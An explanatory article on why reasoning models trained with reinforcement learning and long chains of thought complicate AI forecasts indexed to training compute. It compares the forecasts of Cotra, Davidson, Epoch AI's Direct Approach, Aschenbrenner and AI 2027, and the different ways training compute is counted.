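# Reasoning models and the scoring of AI forecasts based on training compute

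## Training compute, reasoning models and compute-indexed forecasts

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train an AI model. Forecasters have used it to gauge AI progress because it has grown at a fairly steady rate and because models trained with more of it have mostly been more capable. A compute-indexed forecast links a capability to an amount of training compute, and usually links that amount to a year. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI is a well-known example.

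The method suited the language models of 2018 to 2023, which got nearly all their compute in one stage of training. It suits reasoning models less well. These are language models that developers train, largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Some of their ability comes from this extra training and some from computation used while answering, and a single training compute figure doesn't capture either very well.

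Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. A FLOP count measures an amount of work, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, at about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. One H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. People mostly discuss numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The largest training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, according to Epoch AI.

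### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are billions of adjustable numbers that determine how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Pretraining sets these parameters by having the model predict each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. The loss measures how bad the predictions are.

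Reinforcement learning (RL) training comes later and works from results instead of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and a stock of questions in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question the model wrote 16 separate attempts. A program checked the final answers, comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against test cases, and gave each attempt a reward r. The algorithm then worked out how each attempt had done relative to its group:

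A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It adjusted the parameters to make attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, within limits on how far one update could go. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. Each right attempt then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time, as well as a reliable checker.

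DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. Its chain of thought, the working it wrote before each answer, also grew steadily longer, though the reward had no term for length. Late in the run, the team raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both its scores and the length of its answers jumped.

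Inference compute is the computation spent running a trained model on a task, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses roughly fifty times as much as one that writes only the answer, ignoring the compute used to process the prompt. RL training also uses inference compute, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. This is one reason people disagree about what to count as training compute.

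### Three rules of thumb

Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute in FLOP. Then, roughly:

- Training costs C ≈ 6ND.
- Running the model costs about 2N FLOP per token.
- Training makes the best use of a fixed compute budget at about 20 tokens per parameter, or D ≈ 20N.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the rules that a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token to run and 6N to train. Running the model takes two operations per parameter because it multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running total. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as running the model. Both rules omit a term that grows with the length of the text the model is attending to. This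 term hardly matters for short texts, but for a plain transformer (the standard design for language models) with an internal width of 8,192, it equals 2N at a context of about 98,000 tokens. The 2N rule therefore understates the compute used by very long chains of thought.

The 20-token rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Substituting it into the training rule gives C ≈ 6N × 20N = 120N², so N ≈ √(C/120), and the parameter count grows with the square root of training compute. For C = 10^24 FLOP, this gives a model with about 9 × 10^10 parameters, trained on 1.8 × 10^12 tokens, that takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run. The parameter count falls between the best sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues projected, which were 67 billion parameters at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and 175 billion at 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP.

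| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per token when running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^10 | 5.8 × 10^11 | 5.8 × 10^10 |
| 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^11 | 5.8 × 10^12 | 5.8 × 10^11 |
| 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^12 |

Each extra OOM of training compute therefore makes the model a little over three times as expensive to run.

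The figure of 20 tokens per parameter corrected earlier advice. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. They recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla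 scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60.0%. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that one of the 2022 paper's three fits, the explicit formula for loss, describes the (partly reconstructed) data poorly. The other two methods don't use that formula and gave near-equal growth, so the rule of thumb still holds.

Developers, however, no longer follow this rule. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,875 training tokens per parameter. Developers do this to reduce the cost of running the model. A small model trained for far longer than the rule advises costs more to train than an equally good larger one, but less for each token it generates. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that models have been shrinking relative to the 2022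 optimum by a factor of about 0.58 a year.

The rules can be tested on DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1-Zero. It has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for any one token, and the compute rules apply to the active ones. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware allows a rough check. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that training took 55 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. For C to be right, each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about a third of the 16-bit speed of the H100, a closely related chip, and Epoch AI gives 30–40% as the usual rate for large runs, so the training rule's estimate is consistent with the hardware. The 20-token rule would have predicted about 170 billion active parameters, more than four times the actual number, and would have overstated the compute needed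 to run the model by the same factor.

### From a date to FLOP, and from FLOP to a capability

A compute-indexed forecast first turns a date into an amount of compute and then turns the amount into a capability.

Converting a date to FLOP mostly means extending a trend. Epoch AI put the growth of total training compute at about 4 times a year in 2025. At that rate, an order of magnitude takes about 20 months, so a frontier of 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would reach 10^28 in late 2028. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would reach 10^28 in early 2032.

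A compute-based forecast depends mostly on its estimate of how much training compute a capability requires. The forecaster has to explain why 10^28 FLOP, and not 10^26 or 10^31, should be enough for a model to do a particular job. They can do so by extending the trend of benchmark scores against compute or by analogy with another learning process. A tenfold error in this estimate moves the predicted date by 20 months at the 2025 growth rate of training compute.

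This step also assumes that developers will keep allocating compute in much the same way. Gopher and Chinchilla had already shown that the same compute can produce noticeably different models, but the difference came from how one training stage divided its compute, and other developers could copy the better division. For some years, total training compute described a model fairly well. In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act.

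### Reasoning models since September 2024

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's scores rose smoothly both with more RL training and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's existing general model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Going from one attempt to 1,000 increases inference compute by three orders of magnitude but adds no training compute beyond what was used to train the scoring function.

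The gain over GPT-4o also seems to have taken little training compute. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. The joint essay from Epoch AI puts the compute for o1's reasoning training at less than 10% of that for GPT-4o's pretraining, but this is a guess, since OpenAI has published neither o1's training compute nor its base model.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with scores close to o1's. R1-Zero's RL run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, roughly 4% of the chip time used to pretrain its base model. Epoch AI cites a much higher estimate for R1, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP or 20% of pretraining, which assumes that the model generated some 2 trillion tokens during RL. R1-Zero could have generated at most 0.35 trillion under its published settings of 10,400 steps, 512 attempts per step and a maximum of 65,536 tokens per attempt. The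 lower figure looks closer to the truth, but by either estimate a small increase in training compute produced a very large improvement in mathematical ability.

In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3 and said it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Epoch AI interprets the training increase as ten times o1's RL compute, not ten times its total. This seems right, because the OpenAI chart behind the claim includes early versions of o1 with far too little compute to have had a full pretraining run. SemiAnalysis analysts say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as their base model, and that OpenAI's flagship models therefore improved for 18 months through RL and other post-training alone. By contrast, OpenAI scaled pretraining up by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance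 Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

Pretraining still matters, and the frontier models of late 2026 use compute for pretraining, RL and inference. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed the problems that held its pretraining back. RL compute has grown much faster from a low start. The joint essay estimated that it was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and predicted that it would soon make up most of the training compute of frontier models. Most developers publish too little to show whether it now does. Users can often choose how much compute a model uses for inference; OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of benchmark results from August 2026, scores rise with the number of tokens a model uses and then level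 off, and models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results need both.

Models with the same total training compute can thus differ in their amounts of pretraining and RL, and each model's performance can vary with how long it runs, but the forecasts gave only one compute figure. If a model reaches a predicted capability with a tenth of the pretraining a forecast called for, but after heavy RL and with a long chain of thought on every task, it is unclear whether the forecast was too cautious, was wrong about how compute affects capability, or relied on a quantity that no longer determines capability.

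## What the forecasts said about training compute

The single compute figure in a forecast may cover only pretraining, all the FLOP used to produce the model, or that total multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. How much reasoning models complicate a forecast depends on which of these the forecaster meant. The five forecasts here appeared between 2020 and 2025, and most of the later ones build on or respond to the earliest.

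### Cotra's biological anchors (2020)

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. Cotra defined this as a model that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as before. Holden Karnofsky's plain-language summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes, uses a related definition: AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

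The method has two halves. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, supposing that researchers had two to five years to learn how to use that much. She then estimated when a developer could afford that amount. The index is therefore training compute at 2020 levels of algorithmic skill. For most of her estimates she used this formula:

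Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience for a model running at human speed. Her central estimate was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the human brain.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds: how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped.
- P is the number of parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.
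- K and α set how many data points, each one horizon long, a model with P parameters needs. In her worked example K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data points.

The formula multiplies the compute for one data point, F × H, by the number of data points, K × P^α. For a model that learns from every token, it has the same form as the pretraining rule C ≈ 6ND.

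The formula gives a different estimate from the pretraining rule when feedback comes less often. Cotra equated GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading, or roughly three tokens per subjective second. At that rate, a 10,000-token chain of thought lasts nearly an hour. If the only feedback is a reward for the final answer, the whole attempt may amount to a single data point, and H could be as long as an hour, compared with a third of a second for predicting the next token. The compute needed would rise in proportion, by a factor of about 10,000. That is an upper limit, since Cotra noted that H is often much shorter than the task. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played at a strong level with a horizon of about 2 minutes, in games that she estimated to last about 20 minutes.

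Cotra considered every value of H from one second to several years plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three bands, each covering three orders of magnitude:

| Band | Range of H (subjective seconds) | Median H | Median training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 1 to 10^3 | 32 seconds | ~10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 10^3 to 10^6 | 8.8 hours | ~3 × 10^34 |
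| Long horizon | 10^6 to 10^9 | about 1 year | ~10^38 |

Her central values for F and P, with the example's K and α, give about 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP. These are 2 to 20 times her medians, probably because she used ranges for K and α instead of single values. In both sets of figures, the short-horizon and long-horizon estimates differ by six or seven orders of magnitude, and nearly all of that difference comes from H.

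#### The video-game example

Cotra worked through one case in full: the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need several hours to get good at a new game, and she assumed an effective horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. For the model she chose a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second with 3 × 10^9 parameters. The formula then gives:

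3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The last two factors come to about 6.5 × 10^10 data points. Each is an hour of play, so the model would practise for some 7 million years. (The printed line in Cotra's report has 10^11 in place of 3 × 10^9 as the parameter count. That would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so her stated result of 2 × 10^25 fits the smaller number.)

The run would cost $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra called optimistic for 2020. She therefore did not read much into the lack of such a model, because she thought nobody would have spent that much on a skill worth so little. The example also shows that a small model can need a large training run. The model has only 3 billion parameters, few by the standards of language models, but the run is large because each data point takes an hour of play.

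#### Why the horizon might be long

The argument for a long horizon starts with how inefficiently neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and the Dota system trained on 7,000, while human professionals train for a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that nobody was likely to write a learning algorithm that good by hand. Developers would instead use ordinary training to find a model that is itself a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar for humans, over generations that lasted months or years. Her naive default was that it might also take months or years of experience to tell whether one model learns better than another.

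She didn't think every useful model would need this. Models with horizons of minutes or less could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service, routine coding and much of what research assistants do. For a customer-service model, she suggested pretraining on internet text, fine-tuning on call transcripts, and then applying reinforcement learning from people's ratings. For coding models, she suggested rewards based on whether the code runs and passes unit tests. DeepSeek later rewarded R1-Zero in much the same way.

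RL was central to Cotra's picture of long-horizon training. In one version, many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes that lasted subjective years. In another, a model would spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person would then grade the result. To finish such training in a reasonable time, the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a human thinks. Cotra's formula counts all this compute, because F covers everything the model computes while it gathers experience.

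#### Short steps composed into long reasoning

Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. One, which resembles what later happened with language models, was to turn a long-horizon problem into a series of short-horizon ones. People usually make hard decisions through short steps of explicit reasoning that they could explain afterwards. Developers could train a model on those steps, then have it compose them "over and over again" in a long chain of logic or a large search. They could then train the model to directly imitate the answer this slow process reached.

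Cotra credited the idea to earlier work, including Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which improved at board games by learning to imitate the results of its own search. The idea differs from R1-Zero's training, which rewarded final answers and left the model to find its own way of reasoning. But in both cases a model uses extra inference compute to produce better answers than it could give immediately, and training then makes some of that improvement last. Cotra counted this as a way to reduce the compute needed for training. Her formula has no separate term for letting a trained model think longer about a task.

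Cotra was less sure when such methods would work. She found it more plausible that they would reduce horizons to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and said a more accurate model would give short horizons more weight over time.

A real training run would mix short and long horizons, and Cotra's calculations show that the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the training data has to consist of year-long episodes, the average horizon is at least 3.6 days. She also tried a model in which a fraction q of the data goes to horizons of one second, the same fraction of the remainder to ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. With q = 0.8 the average is about 15 minutes, and with q = 0.2 it is about 4.4 years. Uncertainty between those two values of q leaves the compute requirement uncertain by more than five orders of magnitude. Cotra initially thought long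 horizons would account for most of the training compute, but she ended up very uncertain.

Three further anchors used other biological quantities. The lifetime anchor starts from the compute of a human brain over about 32 years, 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. Cotra adjusted this upwards to a median of about 10^27, and then to 10^28 because training runs of the day had not produced transformative AI. The evolution anchor counts the compute of nervous systems since the first neurons and gives about 10^41. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, and gives about 3 × 10^33. Cotra doubted the genome anchor partly because, with so few parameters, a model that learned new video games quickly would have cost only a few million dollars to train, and nobody had produced one despite various attempts.

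### Davidson's takeoff model (2023)

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's framework in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) to ask how quickly AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of human cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson measured training runs in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. If algorithms had become 100 times as efficient, a run of 10^34 FLOP would count as 10^36.

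Davidson's best guess was that 10^36 effective FLOP would train an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and that 10^32 would be enough for 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The gap of four orders of magnitude is a rough compromise. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and ability in humans and chimpanzees suggests about two. If short-horizon training could handle 20% of tasks but the rest needed a horizon of a month, the gap would exceed five. He treated anything from one to eight as possible.

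Davidson then simulated how quickly spending, hardware and software would raise effective compute, including the effect of partly capable AI on research. His median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive work was 2043, against 2053 for Cotra's framework with the same distribution of training requirements. Dates in both frameworks vary considerably with the compute requirement. For requirements of about 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP, Davidson's comparison gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 in Cotra's framework, and 2038, 2044 and 2050 in his own. Crox, a critic whose analysis appears in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts underestimated how fast effective compute would grow.

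More than a year before OpenAI announced o1, Davidson estimated how much inference compute could make up for less training compute. He pointed to an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer might therefore train a model with a tenth of the compute that full automation requires, and make up the difference by giving it 100 times the thinking time.

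Davidson expected developers to have plenty of compute for making a weaker model think longer. If a training run of 10^36 effective FLOP takes about four months, or 10^7 seconds, the hardware must perform 10^29 effective FLOP per second. At 10^16 per second for each copy of the finished model, the same hardware could run 10^13 copies, which matches Davidson's figure of about 10 trillion. That is far more copies of a human professional than the world could use, so a developer could spend most of this capacity on longer thinking by a weaker model. In his example, a model trained with 10^34 FLOP uses the compute that would run 100 billion fully capable AIs to do the work of 1 billion. The developer uses 100 times as much runtime compute in exchange for needing a hundredth of the training compute.

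Davidson thought the trade could lower the training requirement for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. He thought including it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. So in his framework, a system could automate all cognitive work well before any training run reached 10^36 FLOP.

RL fits less clearly into the model. Compute spent on RL counts towards the size of the training run, and better RL methods count as better software, which Davidson defined to include all algorithmic progress. But he listed the omission of data and training environments as a limitation of the model. RL depends heavily on both, and his equations can't represent how a shortage of them would slow progress.

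### The Direct Approach (2023)

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI dropped the comparison with brains and worked from the scaling laws of language models. Epoch AI's explainer *Now this is forecasting* defines their Direct Approach as "directly extrapolating and interpreting the loss of machine learning models".

A model's loss on human text has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training can remove. The other is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This gap also measures how fast an ideal judge reading human text would gain evidence that the model did not write it. If the gap is 0.1 per token, in natural-logarithm units, a judge starting from even odds needs about ln(100) / 0.1 ≈ 46 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. If more training reduces the gap to 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens, the length of a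 long article.

A forecaster can then choose a length that matters, such as that of a research paper, and use a scaling law to find how much compute would make the model's text hard to distinguish from a human's over that length. The reasoning is that a model whose papers pass for a scientist's can do that part of a scientist's job. Other methods may reach the same ability with less compute, so the result is an upper limit on the compute required. Users of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combine this requirement with assumptions about investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to get a probability of transformative AI for each year.

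When Barnett proposed the method in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he thought it would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he also thought existing models of AI timelines were probably worse.

Of the five forecasts, this one is the most closely tied to pretraining. Its scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next token of human text. RL on problems with checkable answers has a different objective, and a model can become much better at mathematics without predicting ordinary text any better. The calculation also leaves out long chains of thought, because the loss measures predictions the model makes without working things out first. The upper limit partly protects the forecast, because it already allows for reaching the same ability with less compute, including through RL and inference.

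### Aschenbrenner's count of the OOMs (2024)

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a simpler argument in June 2024, three months before OpenAI announced o1. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, extends two trends, growth in the physical compute of the largest training runs and improvement in algorithms, each worth about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Together they give the growth in effective compute for base models, meaning models as they stand after pretraining. Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.

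In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner related compute to capability by comparing models to students. GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student. He wrote that another jump of the same size might produce models as good as PhDs or leading experts, and called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. The analogy makes the forecast easy to follow but hard to score, because it includes no FLOP threshold and no test that a model has to pass.

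RL and inference compute fall under a third heading, which Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". It covers ways of getting more out of a base model, such as human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools and software that organises the model's work. He roughly estimated that step-by-step reasoning could be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematics and reasoning problems, and noted that human raters had liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without it. But he found these gains hard to put on the same scale as those under the other two headings, and he left them out of his main chart of effective compute.

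He treated thinking time in more detail, in a table that assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works a 40-hour week:

| Tokens the model can use well | Human equivalent | Extra inference compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | +1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | +2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | +3 OOMs |
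| Millions | Several months | +4 OOMs |

To convert this into training compute, Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 OOMs more compute during play had the same effect as 1 OOM more training. If something similar held for language models, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would equal about 3 OOMs of pretraining, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He offered this rate as a possibility and had no evidence for it from language models.

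He expected that a small amount of RL might be enough to teach models to use the extra time to plan and notice their own mistakes. He also saw RL as a way around the shortage of internet text. He foresaw reasoning models fairly well, even though his 5 OOMs cover only the base model. His prediction that AI would do a researcher's job by 2027 relied on both the base model and the unhobbling. If the base models fell short of 5 OOMs and thinking time made up the difference, the count would be wrong, but the prediction about AI researchers could still come true.

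### AI 2027 (2025)

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. It gives training compute for the early models, with GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025, at 10^27. New datacentres would then allow a run of 10^28, which it describes as a thousand times GPT-4's compute, though by its own figures it is 500 times. The chart labels the next model, Agent-1, with 4 × 10^27, or 200 times GPT-4's compute.

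GPT-4's training compute figure happens to equal Cotra's estimate for a model that learns new video games as fast as a person. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-1 as bad at games it hasn't played before, despite its far larger training run. The two forecasts don't conflict, because Cotra's estimate was for compute spent entirely on training a model to learn games over an hour of play.

The scenario's most important date, the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027, depends little on FLOP figures. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. The team started from measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. They extended the trend and adjusted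 for differences between METR's tasks and real work. The forecast relies on compute indirectly, because the trend would be unlikely to continue without it, but the capability has no FLOP threshold. The team later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

In the story, training also stops being a single run with one compute total. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously with RL on a growing set of games, coding problems and research tasks, and updates its parameters every day. By March 2027, three datacentres full of Agent-2 copies produce synthetic training data, while two others update the parameters. The breakthroughs behind Agent-3 include iterated distillation and amplification, which Cotra had cited in 2020. In this method, copies of the model think for longer, use tools or consult one another, and OpenBrain then uses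 RL to train the model to reach the same results with less compute.

AI 2027 treats inference as a separate demand on chips. Its research pages list an inference compute model alongside the chip production model, and in the scenario OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at once. The supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), counts chip supply in H100-equivalents and treats a chip's processing speed as a guide to its value for training and, less directly, for inference.

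### What each index counted

The forecasts differ most clearly in where compute used for reinforcement learning or for longer answers would fit in each.

| Forecast | What the compute figure covers | RL | Inference compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | The whole training run, at 2020 algorithms | Inside the figure; long attempts raise H | No separate term for longer answers |
| Davidson | Effective compute of the largest training run | Inside, as compute or better software | Can replace 1–3 OOMs of training |
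| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Compute to reach a given loss on human text | No term | No term |
| Situational Awareness | Effective compute of the base model | Outside the count, as "unhobbling" | Outside the count; +4 OOMs perhaps worth +3 |
| *AI 2027* | Training of each early model | Nearly continuous from Agent-2 on | Produces training data and runs the workforce |

Only the Direct Approach rests on pretraining alone. Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude also covers just the base model, but his conclusion about AI researchers depends on gains he left out of that count. Cotra's and Davidson's figures cover RL, so a large RL stage is no reason to reject their forecasts, though it does raise the amount of compute to compare with their thresholds. Longer answers are harder to account for, because Davidson was the only one of the five to build a tradeoff between training and inference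 into a timeline model.

Placing a reasoning model on these scales therefore requires a different compute total for each. For the Direct Approach, the total is pretraining compute. For Cotra, it also includes the RL run and the compute used to generate the attempts the model learned from. For Agent-2, where most of the datacentres are generating training data, the total depends on whether generating that data counts as training.

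## Which computation counts as training compute

People use "training compute" for at least five different amounts, which differ in how much of the work behind a model they include.

| Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Only the run in which the model learns to predict text |
| Final run | Pretraining plus RL and other post-training of the same model |
| Final run with inputs | The final run plus synthetic data, reward models and the teacher of a distilled model |
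| Development | All of that plus the experiments, failed runs and discarded models behind the released one |
| Research budget | All the compute a developer spends on research and training, across all its models |

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Besides RL, it usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers the same way it learned to predict ordinary text during pretraining.

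Each count contains the ones above it, except that a distilled model's teacher may belong to another company, in which case the developer's research budget doesn't include the teacher's training. The forecasts from Cotra's to *AI 2027* all give compute for a model or a training run, not a total for development or research.

### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. Strictly, the student trains to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which hold more information than the one token the teacher would pick. People also use the word loosely for training on text that a stronger model wrote. An essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers lists the compute used to train the student, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce its probabilities. Most counts include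 only the student's training.

In distillation, training the teacher can take by far the most compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, in the loose sense, into a smaller model. One student, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored 72.6% on AIME, against R1's 79.8%. By the 6ND rule, training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and by the 2N rule, generating them with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times the compute used to fine-tune the student.

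It isn't obvious how much of the teacher's training compute to add to the student's. R1 taught students of several sizes, and adding all of R1's compute to each of them would count the same FLOP many times. But leaving it out would understate the compute needed by a developer without a teacher. For a forecast of when a capability first appears, it seems right to include the teacher's compute, because somebody had to train the teacher before the student could exist. The student's own compute is a better guide to how easily other developers can follow.

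Synthetic data is text, problems or whole tasks that a model generates for training. Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o took about 25% of its pretraining compute budget. Developers now generate tasks as well as text. For its coding model Composer 2.5, the software company Cursor had an AI agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then trained the model to rebuild it so that the original tests passed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version.

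Reward models score answers that a simple program can't check. Developers have to train them and then run them throughout RL. Most published totals omit the compute this takes, but *Thomson* (2026) lists it separately, counting 32 Nvidia B200 chips used only to run a language model as a judge in each RL stage of the models it describes.

### Epoch AI's counting rule

Forecasters often score compute questions against Epoch AI's database of AI models. Epoch AI uses the final-run count, which adds pretraining and post-training compute and leaves out ancillary uses such as synthetic data. The sum is unweighted, so one FLOP of RL counts the same as one FLOP of pretraining, although the essay describing this method argues that RL has lately added far more capability per FLOP. The database doesn't adjust for number formats either, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

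Epoch AI's rule also counts the compute used to train the base model, whoever trained it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained with extensive RL. Further RL by Cognition raised the score on Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark from 44.2% to 50.0%. SWE-2's total therefore includes all the compute Moonshot used to train K3. A rule that counted only Cognition's training would give a smaller total.

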